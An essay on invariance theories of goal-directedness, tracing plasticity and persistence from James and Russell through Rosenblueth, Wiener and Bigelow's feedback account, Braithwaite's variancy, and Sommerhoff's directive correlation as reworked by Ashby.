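# Persistence and plasticity: defining a goal as the outcome that stays the same under perturbation

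## Defining a goal by what stays the same when conditions change

To call a system goal-directed is to say that it does something for the sake of an end. A falcon dives to catch prey, a kidney works to keep the water content of the blood steady, and a thermostat turns on the heating to keep a room warm. Whether these cases share anything beyond the way people talk about them is an old question in philosophy and biology. According to one family of theories, developed in the 1940s and 1950s, they share a pattern of behaviour in which the system reaches the same outcome from many starting points, by varied means and despite disturbances. On these theories, the system's goal is the outcome that stays the same. Philosophers call them "cybernetic" or "system-property" theories; "invariance account" is a plainer name for any theory that defines a goal in this way.

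A homing torpedo, which steers by sound, is a standard example. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) describes one that reaches a ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. If the sounds of passing whales pull it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone.

Hitting the ship is an outcome, which depends both on what the torpedo does and on things it doesn't control, such as the ship's position. Turning the rudder ten degrees to port is an action, something the torpedo does that can be fully described without mentioning its result. The noise of the whales is a perturbation, a change that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. A bent fin would also be a perturbation, even though it is part of the torpedo. A new coat of paint would not be one, because it doesn't affect whether the torpedo hits the ship.

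The rudder movements differ from launch to launch, but the torpedo hits the ship each time. We could learn very little from one launch, since an unguided torpedo with a lucky aim could follow the same path and hit the same ship. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made a similar point in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. A person may use a gun for a definite purpose, but the gun's performance doesn't involve reaching a goal. They called a target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, "intrinsically purposeful". They grouped clocks with guns because a clock, though orderly and designed for a purpose, has no final condition towards which its movement tends.

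### Plasticity and persistence

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, condenses what the invariance accounts have in common into two definitions, each relative to some particular outcome:

- **Plasticity.** The system reaches the outcome from different starting points, or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence.** For some range of disturbances, internal or external, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome.

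In its most basic form, the theory is that a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if and only if it is both plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome. The outcome may be a state the system maintains rather than one it reaches. Human temperature regulation works in both warm and cold places and offsets sudden changes in the weather, so by these definitions a body temperature of 37°C is a goal, just as the falcon's catch is.

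Neither definition uses the words "goal", "purpose" or "in order to". This is deliberate, because most of the people who built these theories were reductionists who wanted to say what goal-directedness is in terms that a physicist or an engineer could accept. Tugby defines "disturbance" causally, as whatever would prevent the outcome in the absence of compensation, so the term doesn't presuppose a goal, as "obstacle" normally would. An observer can therefore pick any outcome, however odd, and test whether a system is plastic and persistent with respect to it without first assuming that the system has a goal.

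The qualification "for some range" matters because no system compensates for everything. A torpedo compensates for whales and currents but not for an empty fuel tank. Nobody has given a number for how wide the range has to be.

Authors also disagree about where plasticity ends and persistence begins. Lee and McShea use "plasticity" only for the capacity to find the way from different starting points. Kodaj (2023) does the same in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, using the example of a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat is plastic because it can reach the food from any entrance, and persistent because it takes another route when someone blocks a passage. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's view, which also counts the use of different pathways as plasticity, so the rat's detour is evidence of both properties. Tugby's *Teleology*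 notes that for Richard Braithwaite, another early theorist, a different starting position could mean a different environment, not just another spot in the same maze.

The difference between varying the starting point and varying the path is partly a matter of description. A torpedo that has strayed towards the whales is in effect starting again from a new place, and Lee and McShea remark that one can understand persistence as a tendency to move towards the goal from any arbitrary point. But the choice between starting points and paths does have a consequence, which the example of a rolling stone illustrates below.

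A goal in this sense is different from a function. A stag's antlers have a function, but, as Okasha observes, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers are not a behaviour or a process. A behaviour can have both a goal and a function, and the two may differ. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, which is the goal. The function is the benefit that explains why the habit evolved, and it is probably something correlated with light, such as safety from predators.

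### Romeo, the filings and Russell's five marks

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described this pattern half a century before anyone built a general theory on it. He contrasted objects that stay stuck behind an obstacle with people and animals that find another way to the same end. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it for ever and never pass round its edge. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under the bottom of an inverted jar full of water, although a small sideways movement would free them. Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings when nothing is in his way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. A frog under the inverted jar swims up, meets the glass, then explores and descends until it finds a path round the rim.

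William James compared Romeo's pursuit of Juliet with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The two behave alike unless something blocks the way, such as a wall between the lovers or a card between the filings and the magnet. With the filings, James wrote, "the path is fixed", and whether they reach the magnet depends on chance. Romeo's end is fixed, but he can change his route to it without limit. More generally, James held that inorganic matter reaches a different end when conditions change, while an intelligent agent changes its activity and keeps the same end.

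That is very nearly an invariance account, but James took the pattern as a sign of mind. He thought that in an intelligent agent the idea of the end is already present and helps to determine what the agent does, so he adopted the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means as "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". A useful result alone did not meet this criterion. Plant growth and digestion are useful to the organism, but he was content to suppose that automatic machinery produces them.

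E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, disagreed about the plants. His *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged reprint of a chapter from his 1945 book, gives five marks of directed activity and takes examples from physiology and growth as readily as from behaviour.

1. *Action stops at the goal.* A beetle on its back stops struggling once it is upright, and it also stops if someone gives it an object to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the count is normal, but if an experimenter quickly restores the lost amount by transfusion, the rabbit makes none.
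2. *Short of the goal, action usually continues.* A northern flicker, a woodpecker that commonly lays five to nine eggs, laid seventy-one in seventy-three days while an observer kept robbing the nest.
3. *The action may vary.* *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube, first bends away from a stream of irritating particles. If they keep coming it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into the tube, and in the end breaks loose and swims off.
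4. *The same goal may follow from different beginnings and by different ways.* A newt that has lost the lens of an eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that has nothing to do with forming the lens in the embryo.
5. *Conditions limit the activity without determining it.* A starved flatworm, cut in two, still rebuilds itself as two complete, tiny worms.

The fourth mark is close to plasticity as Tugby defines it, and Russell summed it up by saying that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". The second mark is weaker than persistence in Tugby's sense, which requires changes that keep the system on a path to the outcome. The second mark requires only that action go on, and Russell allowed that such action may be quite stereotyped, like that of the sparrows that kept rebuilding a nest in his roof-gutter each time it was swept away. The flicker certainly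 went on laying, but it is much less clear that it was on a path to a full clutch while an observer emptied the nest every day.

A stone rolling downhill also comes to a natural stop, and Russell conceded that an inorganic system may reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. The two readings of plasticity give different results for such systems. If varied starting points are enough, a stone that always ends up at the bottom of the same valley is plastic, as is a ball in a bowl. Russell therefore emphasized active persistence, alternative means to one end, and results achieved despite difficulties. He held that no inorganic system has these. He thought that all living activity involves a striving, usually unconscious, and that neither mechanism nor conscious purpose explains it.

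James read the pattern as a sign of mind, and Russell as a sign of life. The torpedo is awkward for both views because it corrects its course but has neither mind nor life. Tugby gives two reasons why the invariance theorists deny that it gets its goal from the engineers who built it. First, the idea of an intention already involves a goal, so appealing to the engineers' intentions explains one goal-involving notion by another. Second, designers can be wrong about what they have made. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might steer itself towards innocent people whom its designer never meant to harm.

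### How an end in the future can explain the present

The theorists also wanted a definition in causal terms because explaining an action by its goal can seem to make a later event account for an earlier one. If someone says that the torpedo turned to port in order to hit the ship, the hit seems to account for the turn, even though it comes later and may never happen. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Nagel's description of what critics took teleology (explanation by ends) to involve, which was the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats the biologist Ernst Mayr's four reasons why such explanations remain controversial. They appear to need a special life-force, they appear to need causation that runs backwards in time, they seem to conflict with mechanistic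 explanation for both of those reasons, and they attribute mental processes to things without minds.

Backward causation fails as an explanation of goal-directedness, even if one is willing to consider it. Kodaj, following John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, points out that an event that never happens cannot cause anything. If the future end caused the process, every goal-directed process would have to succeed. But a foetus may die at three months in an accident unconnected with its development, and if that development was goal-directed at all, it was still for the sake of an end it never reached. The successful ending in some merely possible world cannot be the cause either, since what is merely possible has no power to act on anything.

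Vital forces had serious defenders well into the twentieth century. The biologist Hans Driesch called his version "entelechy", and the philosopher Henri Bergson wrote of an *élan vital*. But a force defined as directing an organism to its proper end mostly just names what needed explaining, and it doesn't apply to the torpedo, which isn't an organism.

Explaining goals by appeal to a mind works better, at least for people, because the intention to drink comes before the drinking, as a cause normally comes before its effect. Okasha reports that Nagel recognized this attraction but objected that nothing in a tadpole usefully resembles a wish to become a frog. Kodaj turns this objection into a dilemma. Either seeds and embryos literally form plans, which hardly anyone who speaks of their goals believes, or they only resemble things that form plans, and we still have to say how.

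Plasticity and persistence are an attempt to define a goal as the outcome that stays the same when conditions change. On this account, a torpedo turns to port because of its present state and surroundings, and because it is organised so that it would have turned differently had the ship been elsewhere. The later hit does not cause the turn. We mention the hit because it is common to all the courses the torpedo might have taken, which a list of rudder movements would not show. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that scientists, in rejecting such causes, had also rejected the useful notion of purpose.

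I think this disposes of backward causation, but it comes at a price.

Missed goals are a problem for the basic definitions, as they are for the view that a goal is a future cause. The definitions require the system to reach its goal from several directions, and a torpedo that never reaches the ship does not meet that requirement. The obvious repair is to use counterfactuals, which describe what the system would do if conditions were different, but whether this works is disputed.

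Invariance accounts explain the constancy in different ways. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow attributed it to negative feedback, the correction of behaviour by a signal of the remaining error. Braithwaite appealed to the range of conditions under which behaviour would succeed, Gerd Sommerhoff to a match between behaviour and environment that an earlier event sets up, and Nagel to parts that compensate for one another. Others describe goals as attractors, states towards which a system moves from many starting states, or say that a surrounding field guides the system. Opponents of these accounts say that a goal depends on an inner representation, a history of selection, the way an organism maintains itself, or an observer's interpretation. The disputes are about whether to look for constancy in outcomes or in actions, whether a ball in a bowl has a goal, and how to treat goals that a system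 never reaches or different goals that would produce the same behaviour.

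## Goals read from behaviour: feedback and the range of conditions survived

The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues came out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that used tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, brought in examples from animals and patients.

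They proposed to study all of these in the same way, by looking only at an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and input (the outside events that change it). They called this the behaviouristic method, and contrasted it with a functional method that studies how a thing is organised inside. Functional study shows deep differences between machines and organisms, since machines are mostly metal and organisms are mostly protein and other colloids. But they argued that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both.

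### The classification of 1943

The paper defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything, so the paper narrows the definition in four steps.

They first divided behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, perhaps from a store filled earlier, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it. They looked for purpose only within active behaviour, so a vulture that soared towards a carcass would not count as purposeful however carefully it steered, while one that flapped its way there could.

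"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. All other active behaviour is random, like that of a roulette wheel, which is designed to be random. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary movement. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the movements follow without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. The paper offers this as the reason physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the motor cortex, since the electrode set off the movement but not the purpose. The argument is odd in a paper about outputs and inputs, because it relies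 on people knowing what they have selected without watching their own output, and a torpedo can't report a purpose.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. It calls behaviour that is modified in this way "teleological", redefining teleology as "purpose controlled by feed-back". A homing torpedo qualifies, but a frog striking at a fly does not, because the strike ends before a nerve impulse could travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles and alter it.

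The paper isn't quite consistent here. It also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would seem to rule out purposeful behaviour without it. The frog can still fit that statement, since the sight of the fly directs the strike before it starts, and the paper requires signals only "at some time". The other example, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, is harder to reconcile. If someone has pointed the machine in the right direction, it is difficult to see how it differs from a gun, which the paper denies is intrinsically purposeful.

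Behaviour guided by feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba following a source moves towards the source's current position, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound can smell where a scent is and how strong it is, but gets no information about time, so it can only follow the trail. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction their nervous systems can manage.

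Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that each division in their classification picks out one interesting feature and leaves an "amorphous remainder", and that other schemes would have suited other purposes. The division based on feedback matters most for defining a goal.

### What negative feedback does

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a device's output energy returns as input. In an electrical amplifier, for example, the returned energy adds to the original signal, which is called positive feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant the narrower sense, in which the difference between an object's present state and its goal controls its behaviour. The signal then restrains any output that would carry the object past the goal.

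Gary Cziko's *The Things We Do* pairs a familiar case, the toilet cistern, with a much older one, the water clock of the Greek engineer Ktesibios. The clock needed a steady trickle of water, but water runs faster from a full vessel than from a nearly empty one, so Ktesibios had to keep the level in the vessel constant. A float controls the level in a cistern. When the level drops, the float sinks and opens a valve, which lets water in until the float rises and closes the valve.

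A little arithmetic shows why such a loop produces the same outcome from different starting points. Suppose a system corrects its error at intervals, each time by a fixed multiple *g* of the error it then has. If *e*ₙ is the error after *n* corrections, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *g* *e*ₙ = (1 − *g*) *e*ₙ

With *g* = 0.5, an error of 8 falls to 4, then 2, then 1. An error of −20 shrinks at the same rate. If a disturbance adds 5 to the error partway through, the system removes that too. Each correction depends only on the present error, not on how it arose, so the same rule produces both plasticity and persistence.

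They follow only if *g* is not too large. With *g* = 1.5 the errors are 8, −4, 2, −1, so the system overshoots the goal each time but settles. With *g* = 2.5 they are 8, −12, 18, −27. Every correction is in the right direction, but each one leaves the system further from the goal.

The 1943 paper describes a machine in this last condition. The machine chases a moving light, whose direction and intensity control its path. When the light moves, the machine turns too far. It then receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back, so it overshoots by more, and after a series of widening swings it misses the light. The paper describes the feedback as lacking damping and becoming positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, which means that the correction arrives so late that it adds to the swing.

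They compared this machine to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disorder of movement at rest. But if he picks up a glass of water and tries to drink, the glass swings more widely as it nears his lips, and the water spills. They found the likeness so vivid that they cautiously proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

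The proposal about the cerebellum was a conjecture, because it rested on a resemblance and not on measurements. The comparison between the patient and the machine matters more for the theory of goals. Both fail, so an observer who looked only for successes would find no goal in either. But the observer can tell that each is directed at something from the way it keeps correcting towards it.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

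Seven years later, after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the paper's ideas famous, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked it in detail in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). One of his complaints was that its definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, he pointed out, then a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The word "correlation" did little to narrow the definitions. The paper had not defined it, so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But anything that comes to rest stands in some relation to something. A car that runs out of petrol has supplied its own energy up to then, and it stops at a definite distance from a particular tree, so the 1943 definition allows an observer to call that distance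 the car's goal.

Taylor also objected that the definition leaves out the pursuit of things that aren't there. Suppose a woman searches her house for keys that she left on a train. Her search is clearly purposeful, even though it can't lead her to the keys and they send no signals that could correct it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the three original authors, replied to Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They listed his complaints about behaviour, vagueness, correlation and final conditions, and remarked that there was "little, if anything" in the original paper to which he didn't object. They then described a car chasing a man to run him down, and asked whether it would make an important difference to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were driving the car instead of a person (quoted in *The Things We Do*). It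 would make very little difference to the man, because the car turns when he dodges in both cases.

The example Tugby cites, of a weapon with a goal its designer never intended, comes from the same reply. An engineer might build a torpedo to home on warships but tune it so badly that it homes on hospital ships. If its goal were whatever the engineer intended, the torpedo would still be seeking warships, even though it turns away from every warship it passes. Anyone who wants to predict where it will go, or to avoid it, needs to know the goal that its behaviour shows.

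These examples are less useful against Taylor's own two objections, though feedback does help with the first. The stranded car was never steering by its distance from the tree, so a definition of purpose that required feedback would exclude it. That suggests feedback should have been part of the definition instead of a way to subdivide purposeful behaviour afterwards. But requiring feedback makes the lost keys harder to handle, because an absent object can't send signals.

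One way to avoid this problem is to replace "signals from the goal" with an error measured against a reference. A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 15°C compares its temperature reading with its setting. It receives no signals from a warm room, because there isn't one. For the woman and her keys, though, the setting would have to be something like a memory of the keys. Her goal would then depend on an inner representation, which the behaviouristic method was meant to do without.

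Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties but thought the fundamental ones remained. In his view, purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without implicitly bringing in human purposes, and he observed that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. Moulyn (1951), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that the discussion had overlooked the psychological side of the problem.

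The exchange settled one fairly narrow point, that the goal inferred from a machine's behaviour can differ from the goal its designer intended. It left open the question of absent objects and whether the machine's goal is the same kind of thing as a person's purpose.

### Braithwaite's variancy

Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, approached goals through the theory of explanation. He set out his account in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, and gave a more formal version in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953).

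Braithwaite saw no difficulty where there is a conscious intention. A desire for fresh pasta explains a trip to the grocer's even if the pasta has sold out, as Salmon points out in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). Braithwaite was troubled by rats in mazes and homing torpedoes, where there seems to be no such intention.

His solution starts from a system in some initial state, say a hungry rat at the entrance to a maze. The *field conditions* are everything outside the system that makes a causal difference to what happens in it during the period of interest, such as which passages are open and whether a cat is near. The initial state and a complete set of field conditions together determine a *causal chain*, the series of events in the system from then on. Some chains end in the outcome and others don't. The *variancy* is the class of all the sets of field conditions whose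 chains do. For an initial state *s* and an outcome *G*,

*V* = { *f* : the chain determined by *s* and *f* ends in *G* }

The behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* if *V* has more than one member.

Suppose the maze has two passages to the food, one on the left and one on the right, and the rat prefers the left.

| Field conditions | What the rat does | Reaches the food? | In the variancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
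| A. Both passages open | Goes left | Yes | Yes |
| B. Left passage blocked | Tries left, turns back, goes right | Yes | Yes |
| C. Right passage blocked | Goes left | Yes | Yes |
| D. Both passages blocked | Scratches at the barriers | No | No |
| E. Both open, strong smell of cat | Freezes at the entrance | No | No |

The variancy contains A, B and C, so the rat's behaviour is plastic. The rat uses only two routes, because it does the same thing in A and C. But Braithwaite judged plasticity by the variety of circumstances in which the system reaches the goal, not by the variety of means it uses, so the relevant number is three. In his looser summary, Salmon uses "plasticity" for having more than one way to the goal and "variancy" for success under a wide range of conditions, as if these were two separate features of goal-directed behaviour.

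Counting circumstances makes it easy to qualify as plastic. A second rat might always go left and give up if it can't. It would still reach the food in A and C, because a barrier in the right-hand passage doesn't affect it. Its variancy therefore has two members, so it is plastic by the definition, although it never varies what it does.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised a related worry, that a finer description can make any causal process plastic. Kodaj gives the example of a defective rat that finds the food from only one initial state. If we describe a second state that differs from the first by a single molecule, the rat succeeds from two. Kodaj replies that the outcome and the activity leading to it must be described equally finely. This rules out counting the one-molecule difference, but not the case of the rat that always goes left, since a blocked passage is no finer a detail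 than a meal. A better remedy is to count only perturbations. B is a perturbation, which the first rat overcomes and the second does not, while C is not a perturbation for either rat. But the definition then requires persistence as well as a variancy of more than one member.

### When it is worth saying "in order to"

We can explain why a rat went right by saying that it did so to get to the food. On Braithwaite's account, an explanation like this depends on how the variancy compares with the conditions that are likely to arise. If the variancy includes every set of conditions that one can reasonably expect, the rat will get the food whichever of them holds. One can therefore predict where the rat will end up without knowing which passage is blocked.

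Using such an explanation requires knowing roughly what the variancy contains. One of the two ways to find out is to derive it from causal laws, as an engineer can for a torpedo, given its microphones, steering gear and fuel. But this knowledge already explains each turn of the rudder, so "in order to hit the ship" is only shorthand for a longer causal explanation. Salmon reports that Braithwaite didn't think explanations of this sort were philosophically very interesting.

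Nobody can do the same for the rat, so an experimenter relies instead on a record of trials in which rats reached the food with one passage or another blocked. From those successes she infers that a rat will also reach the food when the maze has a new obstruction. Explaining the rat's behaviour as "in order to get the food" supports a prediction that she has no other way of making, and Braithwaite thought the explanation legitimate and worth having.

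The value of explaining behaviour by its goal depends on what people know. Braithwaite saw no reason why a purely physical and chemical explanation of the rat's behaviour should be impossible in principle. If physiologists completed one, it would still be true that the rat went right to get the food, but saying so would be shorthand for the physiological explanation, as talk of a torpedo's goal already is for its mechanism.

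Braithwaite defined a variancy by what would happen, so condition B belongs to the first rat's variancy even if nobody ever blocks the left-hand passage. But he proposed to learn about variancies by generalising from observed successes, and a system that has never succeeded provides none. Israel Scheffler later exploited this weakness.

### A mechanism and a pattern

Lee and McShea put Braithwaite in a behavioural tradition and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in a mechanistic one, although those three called their own method behaviouristic in their 1943 paper. Both descriptions fit the paper, because negative feedback is a particular causal arrangement, in which error produces correction, but an experimenter can often detect it without opening the object. For instance, the experimenter can put out the light halfway through the chase and see whether the machine still turns when its target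 does. Braithwaite's definition doesn't require any particular arrangement, since the rat's variancy depends only on the set of conditions in which it reaches the food.

The two accounts agree about a working torpedo but disagree about the machine that always overshoots. It has feedback, so Rosenblueth and colleagues could call its behaviour teleological, but if it misses under all conditions, its variancy is empty and Braithwaite could not call it plastic. The frog is the opposite case. It can hit flies in a good number of the many places where they settle, so its variancy is large, but no feedback corrects the strike once it has begun. Feedback during the strike therefore can't be what keeps the outcome constant. Listing the conditions under which the frog succeeds doesn't explain the constancy either, because the list shows only that the direction of the strike matches the fly's position,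 not what makes them match.

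## Directive correlation: behaviour matched to circumstances through a common cause

The direction of the frog's strike matches the fly's position because both depend on where the fly was just before the strike. If the fly stays on its leaf, that earlier position determines where it will be when the tongue arrives. It also determines where the tongue will go, because the fly reflects light into the frog's eye and the frog's nerves use it to direct the strike. If the fly had been on another leaf, the tongue would have gone there instead and still met the fly.

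Gerd Sommerhoff built a theory of purposive behaviour on this arrangement in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He asked how atoms that are "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic" can obey the laws of physics and chemistry and yet form organisms that seem to act with a purpose. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, copied this statement of the problem into his journal, which ashby.info reproduces. Sommerhoff wanted an answer that would hold for people, for organisms without intentions and for inanimate systems, and Okasha notes that Nagel approved of this aim. Sommerhoff later applied the idea to the brain in *Logic of the Living Brain* (1974) and *Life, Brain, and Consciousness* (1990).

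### The definition

Sommerhoff called the relation between the strike and the fly *directive correlation*. It involves four things at three times:

- At time *t*₀ there is a *coenetic variable*, the earlier event on which the rest depends. The name comes from the Greek for "common". In the example, it is the fly's position just before the strike.
- At *t*₁ there are a behaviour and an environmental condition. These are the direction of the tongue and the position of the fly during the strike.
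- At *t*₂ there is a *focal condition*, the outcome that the behaviour and the environment jointly bring about. Here the tongue touches the fly.

The behaviour and the environmental condition don't have to act on each other. They match because of what happened at *t*₀.

A behaviour is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to a focal condition, if the coenetic variable could have had other values and three things hold over a set of those values. First, changing the value would have changed both the behaviour and the environment. Second, each behaviour would have led to the focal condition in the environment that goes with the same value. Third, no behaviour would have led to the focal condition in an environment that goes with a different value.

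Sommerhoff labelled the four events CV, R, E and G, with subscripts for the times. The formulas below are a reconstruction of his definition, not his own notation. Let *c* be a value of the coenetic variable, *r*(*c*) the behaviour that follows from it and *e*(*c*) the environmental condition that follows from it. Let *G*(*r*, *e*) mean that behaviour *r* in environment *e* leads to the focal condition. Then for a set *C* of at least two values:

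*G*(*r*(*c*), *e*(*c*)) for every *c* in *C*

not *G*(*r*(*c*), *e*(*c*′)) for every *c* and *c*′ in *C* with *c* ≠ *c*′

These two lines imply that the behaviour varies. If it were the same for two values, *c* and *c*′, then *r*(*c*) would succeed in *e*(*c*′), because *r*(*c*′) does, and this would contradict the second line. The same argument shows that the environment must vary too.

The definition depends on what would have happened for other values of *c*, so it can apply to a single strike at a fly. Tugby therefore lists Sommerhoff with Nagel among the theorists who require mechanistic or modal constraints (constraints on what is possible) as well as a pattern of behaviour.

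### A gun and three approaches

Suppose an aircraft may approach a gun from the west, the north or the east. Its course at *t*₀ is the coenetic variable. That course determines where the aircraft is when the gun fires at *t*₁. The crew also measure it and use it to aim, so it determines the gun's direction as well. The focal condition is a hit at *t*₂. With ordinary shells, the nine combinations come out like this:

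| Aircraft comes from | Gun aimed for west | Gun aimed for north | Gun aimed for east |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| North | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| East | Miss | Miss | Hit |

If the gun tracks the aircraft, the combination of its aim and the aircraft's position always falls on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The combinations on this diagonal are the only hits. The gun's aim is therefore directively correlated with the aircraft's position over all three approaches.

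A gun rusted into place pointing north hits any aircraft that comes from the north. It fails the definition because it would miss an aircraft from the west or the east. Shrinking the set of values to "north" alone doesn't help, since the definition requires at least two values.

Now suppose that the crew track the aircraft just as carefully, but a battery of guns fills the whole sky with explosions, so that the aircraft is hit wherever the guns point. All nine combinations are now hits. The aim still varies with the aircraft's course, but it does not affect whether the aircraft is hit. The barrage does not meet the definition because mismatched pairs succeed as well as matched ones.

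The same clause of Sommerhoff's definition excludes the rat that always went left, which Braithwaite's definition counted as plastic, because that rat goes left whether the maze is open or a barrier closes the right-hand passage. The rat that goes right when the left passage is blocked, and left when the right passage is blocked, satisfies Sommerhoff's definition over those two conditions. The coenetic variable is the experimenter's earlier choice of where to put the barrier.

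But the clause is stricter than necessary. The better rat also goes left when both passages are open. If we add that condition, its left turn works in two environments, so a mismatched pair succeeds and the correlation no longer holds over the full set of three. A gun whose shells burst widely enough to hit an aircraft on a neighbouring course would fail the clause for the same reason. A weaker clause, that each behaviour must fail for at least one value in the set, would include the better rat and this gun but still exclude the rusted gun and the barrage.

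### How much the behaviour covers, and how long the matching takes

Sommerhoff measured the degree of directive correlation by the range of values of the coenetic variable over which the matching holds. A gun that can follow an aircraft through a half-circle has a higher degree than one that can follow it through only part of that half-circle.

This works well when one range contains the other, but less well for comparing a gun with a frog, because aircraft courses and the positions of flies have no common scale. Counting the values in each range doesn't help, since an observer can always get a larger number by dividing "west" into "west" and "slightly north of west". Woodfield's worry about finer descriptions therefore still applies in a milder form, because they affect how strongly directed a system seems to be, though they no longer decide whether it has a goal at all.

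Sommerhoff also distinguished kinds of adaptation by the time between the coenetic variable and the matching that results from it. The delay is a fraction of a second in short-term adjustments, such as the frog's strike, but may be days or years in learning. Suppose a rat learns over a week that the food is in the left arm of a maze. Where the experimenter put the food that week determines both where it is today, if she hasn't moved it, and which way the rat turns.

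In evolution, the matching takes many generations. The colour of a forest's bark over past centuries helps determine both the colour of the bark now and, because predators eat the conspicuous moths, the colour of the moths now. Since no individual moth adjusts its colour, the claim that the moths would have been paler on paler bark is about the population, and it is true only if the population would have included paler moths for predators to overlook.

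One act may involve several of these at once. The fly's position sets the direction of a frog's strike in an instant, but it took evolution to produce a frog that strikes at things the size of a fly. Behaviour can therefore be well matched over one period and badly matched over another. When a frog strikes accurately at a drifting scrap of leaf, its short-term adjustment is good, but it is following a rule suited to a world in which small moving things are usually food.

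The division depends on which earlier event we call the coenetic variable. The aircraft's later position and the gun's aim both depend on the aircraft's course when the crew measured it, but they also depend on the orders the pilot received an hour before. If we chose the orders, a matching that took seconds would seem to have taken an hour. A natural rule is to choose the latest event on which both the behaviour and the circumstances depend.

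### Ashby's rewriting

Ashby had been working on a general theory of regulation, by which he meant keeping some quantity within limits despite disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he reproduced Sommerhoff's diagram and matched its terms with his own, with the caveat "If I am not misinterpreting him". He matched the coenetic variable with the disturbance, the focal condition with the outcome, and the environmental circumstances with a table that gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response.

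He returned to the subject for years. *Volume 22 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which runs from 1958 to 1961, has one entry that he summarised as "Another way of writing Sommerhoff's directive correlation" and a later one summarised as "Directive correlation quite simply". He published a version in set theory in 1967, and Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, restated it with three mappings:

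- φ takes each disturbance *d* to an event in the system under regulation.
- ρ takes each disturbance to a response by the regulator.
- ψ takes an event in the system and a response together to an outcome.

Let *G* now be the set of good outcomes. The regulator is good if

ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(*G*)]φ

The right-hand side pairs each disturbance with all the responses that would give a good outcome. The formula requires every response the regulator makes to be one of these, which means ψ(φ(*d*), ρ(*d*)) is in *G* for every disturbance *d*. Conant and Ashby added a condition to ensure that ρ supplies a response, because a regulator with no responses would otherwise satisfy the formula.

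In one example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture at that moment. A coenetic variable can therefore combine many quantities, some of them inside the system whose behaviour is in question. The formula doesn't require the quantities to be continuous or even measurable on a scale.

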